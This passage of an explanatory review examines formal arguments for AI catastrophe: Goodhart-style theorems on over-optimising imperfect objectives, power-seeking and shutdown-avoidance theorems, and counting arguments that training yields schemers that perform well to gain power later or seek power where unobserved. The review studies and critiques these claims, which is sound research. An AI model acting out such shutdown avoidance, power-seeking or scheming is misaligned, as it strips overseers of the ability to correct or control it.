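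Two assumptions produce that total. The first is that safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The formula depends on how many bits are needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than are needed to describe that outcome in full. If one future in a thousand were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to pick out a safe one, even if its full description took terabytes.

The second is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so knowing that people dislike one outcome gives no information about an almost identical one. Human preferences are not like this. Anyone who learns that a blackout in March is bad can guess that one in April is too. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything in a group has the same value. The result then depends on whether the agent can reach a group. They argue that this may change little,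 because if the outcomes in a group are all possible or all impossible together, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them. That seems doubtful for broad groups. A grid operator can nearly always reach the group "the lights stay on until Friday", but could not produce one exact log of sensor readings. If some group had an attainability of one half, with t and b as before, the minimum would drop to about 5 bits.

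The minimum amount of information that the theorem requires of a safe objective is therefore enormous only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or no broad class of outcomes is reliably within reach. A small minimum would not be reassuring either, because an objective can exceed it and still be unsafe.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer supplies, some objective using no more than that many bits, combined with some amount of optimisation pressure, does better than the uninformed policy. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The railway with a rare crash, for example, gets its best results at moderate pressure. But the theorem gives no method for finding the right amount of pressure, and a designer who cannot measure human value directly may not notice having passed it.

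### When extreme scores come from errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used to train language models, is a more concrete case. People compare a language model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and supplies the reward. Engineers penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. They hope this will keep it from giving answers that the reward model badly misjudges.

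*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this protection depends on how common very large errors are. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.) The paper defines the reward as true usefulness plus an error. The error is "light-tailed" if the probability of larger values falls at least exponentially with their size, and "heavy-tailed" if it falls more slowly.

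Suppose a model learns to give answers that the reward model scores at a million or more, but only once in every 100,000 answers. This raises the average reward by at least 10. If the original model's chance of a score above x was 1/x², a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015. If that chance was e^(−x), a light tail, the divergence is about 10. With a heavy tail, the average reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays tiny and the model becomes no more useful. With a light tail, and errors that are independent of usefulness, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty lets usefulness grow without limit.

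They then tested two reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion weights, on tens of thousands of random or machine-written passages. The scores looked light-tailed in most of the tests and ambiguous in one. A search for passages with inflated scores also found little to exploit. Using the best of them 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 units. Kwa and colleagues add that errors in practice are probably not independent of usefulness, and that future reward models may have heavier tails. "Catastrophic" in their title means only that the trained model is no more useful than the one it started from.

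*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from related theorems, which compare the tail of the error with the tail of the true goal. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy continues to help. As the error's tail grows relatively heavier, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complicated and the error can grow in many directions. They want a limit on how far developers optimise, since nobody can tell in advance where optimisation becomes harmful.

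Not knowing the shape of the tail is a good reason for caution, but it does not make the harmful regime likely. Their other main point is that training never fully achieves its objective, because networks have limited capacity, data are finite and the search stops early. This adds another gap between what people want and what they get, but it also means that theorems about perfect maximisation of the training objective do not describe the systems that training produces.

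### From a possible disaster to a probable one

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives exist but do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they acknowledge this gap, the largest in their results. In the continuous case, they call the objective in their proof unnatural and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural objectives would fit human values well.

The railway example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose the objective is wrong about one of the four states, chosen at random, and gives that state a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A perfect maximiser chooses the crash only if the error falls on the crash and the score exceeds 0.9, which has a 1 in 40 chance of happening.

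Errors in the objective matter more when there are more states to choose from. Suppose a junction has a million possible settings, people rate none of them above 0.9, and the objective gives random scores to a random 1 per cent of them. About 1,000 of those 10,000 wrong scores will exceed 0.9, so a perfect maximiser will almost certainly pick a wrongly scored setting. Because the errors fell at random, that setting will on average be only as good for people as one chosen blindly.

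Whether that is a disaster depends on how common tolerable outcomes are. Choosing a delivery route at random leads to a long drive, but a random arrangement of all the matter on Earth would almost certainly leave nobody alive. This is why Marklund and colleagues' argument depends so heavily on their assumption about unrelated objectives, and why Extremity becomes easier to support as Reach grows.

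Errors in trained systems are not random, though. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple objectives, which might make it possible to calculate a probability of catastrophe. They point out that the result would depend on the definition of simplicity, and that changing the definition can give a particular objective almost any probability. Any estimate therefore needs evidence about what training favours.

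All the results that show harm also concern very strong optimisation, and most describe only what happens in the limit. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training a network before deploying it, and that a network with fixed weights is not explicitly maximising anything. It might behave as if it were, but they leave that question to future work.

### What a model of extinction would need

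None of these models contains anything that corresponds to human extinction. The bad outcome is a train crash in one example and unhappy diners in another. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a model would have to include before anyone could use it to test the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would wipe out humanity. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

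Their method is to break the argument for extinction into steps and ask what each step requires. They compare it to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot settle that dispute, however precise it is in other respects. For extinction they list four requirements:

- The things people care about must not be basic building blocks of the model. A world with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying a goal.
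- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent the extinction of humanity.
- The agent must have some way round the restrictions on it, such as acting through other people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using effects that its designers did not know about.

The model must also be a serious attempt to describe reality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes fail the first test, because the model lists from the start what people value. The railway also fails it, and its AI system can only move two switches.

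A model that met every requirement might be too complicated for anyone to solve. Kovarik and colleagues think this could leave the danger "invisible" to present scientific methods, because testing for it directly would mean building the dangerous system. They see more hope in splitting the question into smaller ones. The theorems on imperfect objectives already address one of these, by showing how maximising an objective can damage values it omits or mis-scores. They don't cover how a system would gain the means to threaten everyone, though other theorems address whether most goals reward gaining power.

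### Quantilisers and other ways to hold back a search

If the danger comes from optimising an imperfect objective too hard, an obvious remedy is to optimise it less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor for a system called a quantiliser. Its example is an AI system that maximises its stock market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would rank actions by the same objective, but instead of taking the best one, it would pick at random from the top-ranked fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions human traders usually take.

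With q = 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. On the railway where a crash has a base probability of one in a million, the quantiliser causes a crash once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise sends both trains straight on, while a perfect maximiser causes a crash every time. By Yudkowsky's measure, choosing from the top tenth applies about 3.3 bits of optimisation pressure, and a smaller q applies more.

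The protection depends on the base distribution. If all four railway states start out equally likely and q is one half, the quantiliser chooses between the crash and the best state with equal probability. The expected human value is then 0.45, lower than the 0.50 from choosing at random. The protection also weakens over long plans. If q is one tenth and the system quantilises each step separately, each step can become up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a harmful plan of ten steps can become up to ten billion times as likely. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but then the system can hardly find anything that people would almost never have tried, which is a large part of the reason for using a powerful search.

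Heavy-tailed errors also limit the benefit. Kwa and colleagues analyse a chooser, much like a quantiliser, that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of usefulness and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually makes the accepted options no better on average than unselected ones.

Another approach is to keep correcting the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can steadily improve outcomes if they regularly replace the robot's objective with one based on the attributes that matter most at the time. The robot must not waste resources, must change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and must not interfere with the corrections. Neth replies that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters, and suggests the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse. Even that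 rule requires people to notice the decline in time and the system to let them switch it off.

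## Theorems on whether most goals reward gaining power

In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on even if it does not fear death, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Staying on would help with almost any other errand too. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals make the same means useful, as staying on is here. If power is one of those means, the claim supports the part of Extremity that says pursuing a wrong goal hard rewards taking power from people.

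### Means that suit almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to show certain "drives", such as improving itself and protecting its goals, unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) thought the word "drive" misleading, since filing a tax return serves most people's goals but nobody has a drive to do it. His own list of convergent means has five items: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He paired the list with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a modest goal doesn't make an agent safe. An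 agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about.

Bostrom attached qualifications that later summaries often drop. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that competes with others of similar strength may not benefit from grabbing resources, and he admitted that nobody yet understood such strategic cases well. He was also vague about how many goals and which situations the thesis covers.

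### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced the vague "wide range of goals" with something they could count. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects the reward attached to each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. An optimal policy maximises the total discounted reward.

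They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, R(s) is its reward for state s, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R collects starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent did not control. The total would grow without limit as γ approached 1, so the fraction in front converts it into something like a reward per step.

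Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for ever, so its power is ½, the average of one draw. An agent that can go straight to either of two states and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws. With 99 such states to choose from, its power is 0.99.

Power in this sense depends on which reward functions are averaged, so Turner and colleagues needed a definition of "most" reward functions that doesn't assume which are likely. They take one set of rewards, assign it to the states in every possible order, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, whatever rewards they start with, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the first action as the second.

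In a toy case, an agent can end up in a library, in a garden or shut down, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four. With a million end states, shutdown is best in only one in a million assignments.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward assignment makes shutdown better than the garden, exchanging those two rewards makes the garden better than shutdown. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the garden, so shutdown can at most tie with the garden, and it loses once the agent can also choose the library. The general theorem applies the same swap to whole regions of the world. One option wins under more reward assignments than another if the futures it allows include a relabelled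 copy of those the other allows, plus additional ones.

The shutdown result concerns a patient agent, one that maximises its average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. If the game's rules stay the same but the rewards can be anything, the agent does better by dodging the ghosts under most reward functions, because death leads to a single "game over" screen and survival leaves thousands of possibilities open.

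It is not true by definition that most goals reward gaining power. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which one move leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔, but when rewards are random, the move to the lower-power state is best two times out of three.

They also acknowledged that the theorems cover only finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and policies that are exactly optimal, which learned policies rarely are. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems also count every reassignment of rewards equally, although developers try to choose good ones. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to agents that are nearly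 optimal. It proves that a state that gives more power to an optimal agent also gives more to one that is close enough to optimal, but nobody knows whether trained networks are that close.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's definition moves from the claim that certain means would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls these claims apart and adds another that the argument for catastrophe needs:

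- Power would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The philosopher Thorstad uses himself as an example. He hopes to be paid every month because money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that a state can seek power without wiping out its rivals, since it may place some value on the people who live in them.

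The obvious reply is that an AI system may have no such scruples. That is a claim about Mismatch, and Thorstad answers that the argument needs a severe mismatch. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument needs a system that gives far too little weight to people losing control, or that values something else so much that it outweighs everything else. He argues that the known cases of badly learned goals mostly involve very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, Russell's example of a goal taken too literally, and the model refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do while searching for its own plans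 under pressure to score well.

### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem itself is that it proves the wrong thing. Avoiding shutdown explains why a system already bent on disempowering people would be hard to stop, which supports Success, but not why the system would want to disempower them. Seeking power in the formula's sense doesn't explain this either, since an agent that wants to save the whales also does better from a state with more options.

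Another objection is that a simple change to the world reverses the count. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If 998 dreams replace shutdown in the toy case, alongside the library and the garden, the best end state is a dream in 998 cases out of 1,000. By the same reasoning, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland and staying there.

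If this is right, the danger could easily be removed by offering every AI system a Dreamland. Those who reject the conclusion will probably reply that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply but points out that it abandons the counting argument.

The answer seems right, but it weakens the theorem considerably. If the 998 dreams count as one, the chance of shutdown returns to one in three. But the same correction applies to the million end states that made avoiding shutdown look almost certain. Many of them may differ only in where some dust has settled, and a goal that has nothing to do with dust does not distinguish them. If they fall into two groups, and the agent values all the states within a group alike, the chance of avoiding shutdown drops from near certainty to two in three. A defender can say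 that the goals people train into AI systems mostly concern the outside world, where outcomes differ in ways that matter to those goals, whereas dreams of different sheep are much alike. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals training produces, which the theorem cannot establish.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. The same doubt applies to any argument based on counting possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. However, Thorstad's own case is reassuring only because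 whatever formed his values worked, and the dispute is about whether training works as well.

Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), also raises what he calls the wise fool problem. The models assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis offers a reply, since an agent might fully understand those reasons and not be moved by them. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but wants an argument that it will happen.

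### What random desires favour

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the assumption Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about its choices. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is to seize power and the other is to dance.

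When there are more options or a series of decisions, Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. If the values it gives to single outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the value of an option certain to produce one outcome has the same standard deviation. The value of an option equally likely to produce any of a hundred outcomes is their average, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so that option is seldom the best or the worst available. Sia leans towards keeping its desires because a later self with different ones might choose something it does not want now. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this last point, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

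The bias closest to Turner and colleagues' result is towards options that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. If there are a hundred prizes in all, the first is the best only one time in a hundred, so Sia will nearly always wait.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so if its desires are random, Sia is biased towards playing. The same bias might work against killing off humanity, which could leave Sia with fewer decisions to make because other agents keep forcing new ones on it. A bias towards an act also does not make the act likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion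 choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

Gallow's even odds between any two options don't rule out a bias towards acquiring resources. If 99 of Sia's 100 possible plans begin with acquiring resources, Sia will probably begin that way, although no single plan is favoured over any other. In a discussion with critics, Gallow agreed that the number of such plans creates a bias towards them. He added that an early step which opens up many later choices also leaves more to chance, which creates a bias against it, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. His model also treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others, so it has the same problem as Dreamland.

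### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis by describing power differently. An agent's position gives it a set of prospects it can bring about, where a prospect is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every prospect that another does and some more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the set in every direction, practically every agent will choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

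Survival nearly always passes the weaker test. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been shut down, so the prospects shutdown offers are also available if it stays on. Gallow's roulette example does not contradict this, because there the agent accepts a risk of death in exchange for more choices.

Most real choices, however, remove some options while adding others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. A second position might let it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

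| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of tripling one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which position gives more useful power depends on what the agent wants.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for any agent that maximises expected value, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a lot about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but much less in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it might want. Bostrom's own remarks about competition suggest the same.

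Suppose an agent rates near-absolute power at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and its present situation at q. Trying for power is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than q. An agent at q = 0.95 needs better odds than 95 per cent, while one at q = 0.05 would try with a 1 in 15 chance. The agent's scruples also matter. If it cares enough about people to rate a victory over them at only 0.5, it will not attempt one while its present situation is worth 0.6, even if it is sure to win.

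Gaining power need not mean taking it from others, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, and each would give way if anyone asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, so the danger to people depends on Mismatch here too.

### A case that does not rest on counting

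The best reply to the critics is about training rather than random goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that gaining resources or influence often leads to results that training rewards, so training may reinforce power-seeking regardless of what most conceivable goals would favour. It cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. Developers can penalise the power-seeking they notice, but this may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching. That is a problem for Carlsmith's hope that training against visible power-seeking would achieve much of what is needed.

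Thorstad's complaint that rearranged values have no influence on a real agent also fails against this argument, because rewards in training do shape a real agent. But the argument is empirical, and the strength of the effect will vary with the tasks, since a system that runs a company can gain a great deal of influence and a delivery planner that can only reorder addresses can gain none.

For Extremity, the theorems support a conditional claim. If an agent plans far ahead and pursues its goal hard, it will usually have some reason to avoid being shut down and to keep its options open, and near-absolute power would be useful to it whatever its goal. It has reason to take that power from people only if it gives their interests little weight, has a good chance of winning and would gain much more than it risks. The theorems do not show that training produces such agents.

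## Counting arguments about plans and goals, and what training selects

The theorems on power-seeking count reward functions. Of two other arguments for the danger, one counts the plans that would accomplish some enormous task, and the other counts the goals that would produce good behaviour in training. According to both, most of these plans or goals are dangerous. Predicting that a search will find a dangerous one requires a further claim about how the search selects, because a search can easily find a rare plan or goal if anything favours it.

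### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger set out the argument about plans in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines a task far beyond present human ability, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. Somebody draws a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to come up. All that this person knows about the plan is that carrying it out would accomplish the task. Bensinger claims that pressing a button to execute it would very probably kill everyone. His reasoning has five steps:

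1. The task is so hard that accomplishing it usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats.
3. Human bodies, and the air, water, food and sunlight they need, are resources. People are also potential threats, since they could build a rival AI.
4. Most of the plans that succeed therefore kill people.
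5. Current machine learning is on course to produce things more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses.

Bensinger applies instrumental convergence to the plans themselves, so his argument, like Bostrom's, covers a person who carries out a plan that a machine has printed. If it works, it supports Extremity without any theory of what AI systems want, or whether they want anything.

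The move from step 2 to step 4 is less secure than it looks, because the draw favours short plans. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a plan's chance of being drawn, and an instruction to seize the world's power stations takes 50 bits to write. Adding that instruction makes a plan about 10¹⁵ times less likely to be drawn. If the plan works one time in a thousand without the instruction and always works with it, learning that the drawn plan succeeds favours the version with the instruction by a factor of only a thousand, so the version without it is still far more probable.

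A defender can answer that the shortest successful plan may be a compact program that searches for anything that works, with brain emulation as its only criterion, rather than a list of laboratory steps. Such a program would need many extra bits to protect people and none to ignore them. This is a good answer for tasks whose steps nobody can write down, but it makes the argument depend on Bostrom's worry about a powerful search with a crude criterion.

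Step 5 connects the thought experiment to real machines, but no real search draws plans at random from all possible texts. Random sampling is already hopeless at 100 bits of optimisation pressure, and finding a working plan for brain emulation would surely take far more. Practical searches start with better candidates. A language model proposes plans that resemble human writing because it learned from human writing, and further training moves its proposals towards those that score well.

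The more selection there is, the less protection this gives, as with the rare crash at the railway junction. If one in a million of a model's proposals would be lethal, a batch of 1,000 plans will probably contain none of them. A batch of a billion will contain about a thousand, and the search may well select one of those if ruthlessness raises the score.

Bensinger conceded in a footnote that neither random plans nor human geniuses are a particularly good approximation of machine learning. He argued that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and that plans from powerful AI will be neither. He also denied that imitating people makes a system humanlike, since a program can model clouds without being a cloud. That is true, but a developer could ask such a system which plan a person would choose, and the plans people would choose are very different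 from the full set of plans that work. But nobody has a plan for a task beyond human ability, so the system would have little to imitate. Bensinger's comparison is therefore weakest for systems that mostly imitate, and it improves as developers select harder for results that no human has achieved.

### Many goals that fit the same training

The argument about goals generalises from the maze agent that went for red things instead of doors. More varied mazes would separate those two goals, but other goals would still fit the training record. If many goals fit it and few of them are safe, training would seem likely to produce an unsafe one.

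*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the most worrying version, which is close to Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive alignment. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. His example is a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of activity that training scores. To do well without scheming, the model must want coins in that episode, something very closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want almost anything beyond the episode, because performing well now serves nearly any such goal if it leads to power later. The argument goes that there are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so training should, other things being equal, produce a schemer.

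The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises to examples it has not seen must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything on the rest. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by the counting argument's logic, training should always produce networks that memorise.

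They gave the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem has more than 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers on the 992 training problems barely reduces the number of digits. A typical assignment that meets this requirement gets about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, far fewer than real networks do.

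Some networks fit their training data almost perfectly but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks, which scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent, even though the bad ones were close by in the space of possible weights.

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Bertrand's paradox illustrates this with the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The probability is a third if one picks the chord's two ends at random, a half if one picks a random point along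 a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, and a quarter if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, a count of goals gives no probability without a description of how training selects them. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

### Strict and hazy counting

Carlsmith had already rejected the argument that Belrose and Pope parodied. He calls it the strict counting argument and compares it to the claim that nobody could build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, but each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps could then overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. But this helps only if something in training favours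 non-schemers, and rewarding good performance does not separate two systems that perform equally well.

Carlsmith does find a "hazy counting argument" persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is unprincipled. Belrose and Pope answered that the hazy version has the same flaw, since there are also many ways for a model to memorise its training data.

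In reply, Carlsmith imagined a man named Bob going out for dinner in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it would be odd to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. Learning that he recently went golfing, although the city has more cinemas than golf courses, should not change this much. Carlsmith thought it would also have been reasonable to give memorisation substantial weight before anyone had tested whether networks generalise. The finding that they do is evidence of one bias in training, but someone still has to show that the same bias works against schemers.

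This seems a good reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't justify any particular probability. Carlsmith's estimate is about 25 per cent, for a goal-directed system somewhat better than humans that understands its situation and was trained on varied long tasks with standard methods. That is about 250 times Belrose and Pope's figure, though theirs covers future systems in general. Refuting the counting argument isn't enough to support a figure as low as theirs, because that would take positive evidence that training disfavours scheming.

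### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Hubinger objected, in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the parody should count the programs, or the settings of a network's weights, that produce each function. It instead counts the functions themselves, each of which is a complete list of inputs and outputs. Many different programs draw the same straight line, and adding irrelevant comments to any of them makes more.

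If a general rule takes up 50 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the other 950 are free, so 2⁹⁵⁰ programs of that length follow the rule. If memorising the training answers takes up 500 bits, only 2⁵⁰⁰ programs do that, even counting every possible behaviour on new examples. This count correctly predicts generalisation, so the parody no longer refutes counting arguments in general.

The improved count may or may not favour schemers. In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. He reasoned that a design with a goal left to chance is easier to specify than one with the goal of being helpful, so more programs have it. Byrnes acknowledged that deception requires extra long-term planning, but said that anyone discussing powerful AI has already assumed this ability. He also accepted that deception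 takes more computation while the system runs, which counts somewhat against it.

Suppose that leaving the goal free saves 100 bits. If scheming needs no extra machinery, schemers outnumber the alternative by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If the machinery takes 120 bits, the alternative outnumbers schemers by 2²⁰, or about a million, to 1. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the savings, partly because both schemers and non-schemers must represent concepts such as honesty and reward in detail. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real network.

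Later restatements have kept the same division. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI would steer towards something other than its training target "because there are many ways to perform well in training". Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution modifies proteins that already work, and AI developers start from human data and existing systems, so neither draws at random from everything possible. Gyges concludes that careless developers could cause doom, but that the number of possibilities does not make it inevitable.

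The comparison is a good objection to treating training as a random draw. It is less reassuring about schemers, because natural selection favours proteins that work, while training favours systems that do well on what their developers can measure. When a system can do well on those measures without working as intended, a better starting point helps only if the system stays close to it.

### What training favours

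A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some solutions over others for reasons other than how well they fit the training data. This bias could come from the network's architecture, if most weight settings that fit the data also generalise, or from gradient descent, if it tends to find settings that generalise unusually well. To distinguish these explanations, researchers compare networks trained by gradient descent with networks whose weights they choose at random, keeping only those that fit the training data.

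Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, reported that two variants of gradient descent found particular functions about as often as random sampling would among networks with no training errors. Direct random sampling is too slow at any scale, so they approximated its results mathematically. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared two probabilities for each function: that gradient descent would find it, stopping once the training errors reached zero, and that random weights would produce it given the same training data. The two probabilities were close, though not identical.

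Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, guessed random weights until they found a network that classified every training example correctly. This is feasible only with very few examples, where the guessed networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024) disputed the result. With up to 32 training examples and two categories, their guessed networks did worse than trained ones. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the measure of error. Yang and colleagues, using much larger training sets and estimation methods from physics, then found that typical networks with low training error often matched or beat carefully trained ones.

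Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the conflict came from the amount of data. They studied small image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. Their method takes a random walk through the weight settings and steers away from accuracy levels it has often visited. The amount of steering needed at each level shows how common that level is. Some runs took more than three weeks. The table gives results for the smallest network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with ten categories each, so blind guessing would score 10 per cent. "Random" means the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that classify every training image correctly.

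| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With 30 images, gradient descent roughly doubles the accuracy of a typical random fit. With 600 images, its lead falls to 13.5 points on digits and 9.1 on clothing. The lead also shrinks in most other comparisons. Architecture therefore explains much of the generalisation, and gradient descent adds to it, at least in these small networks.

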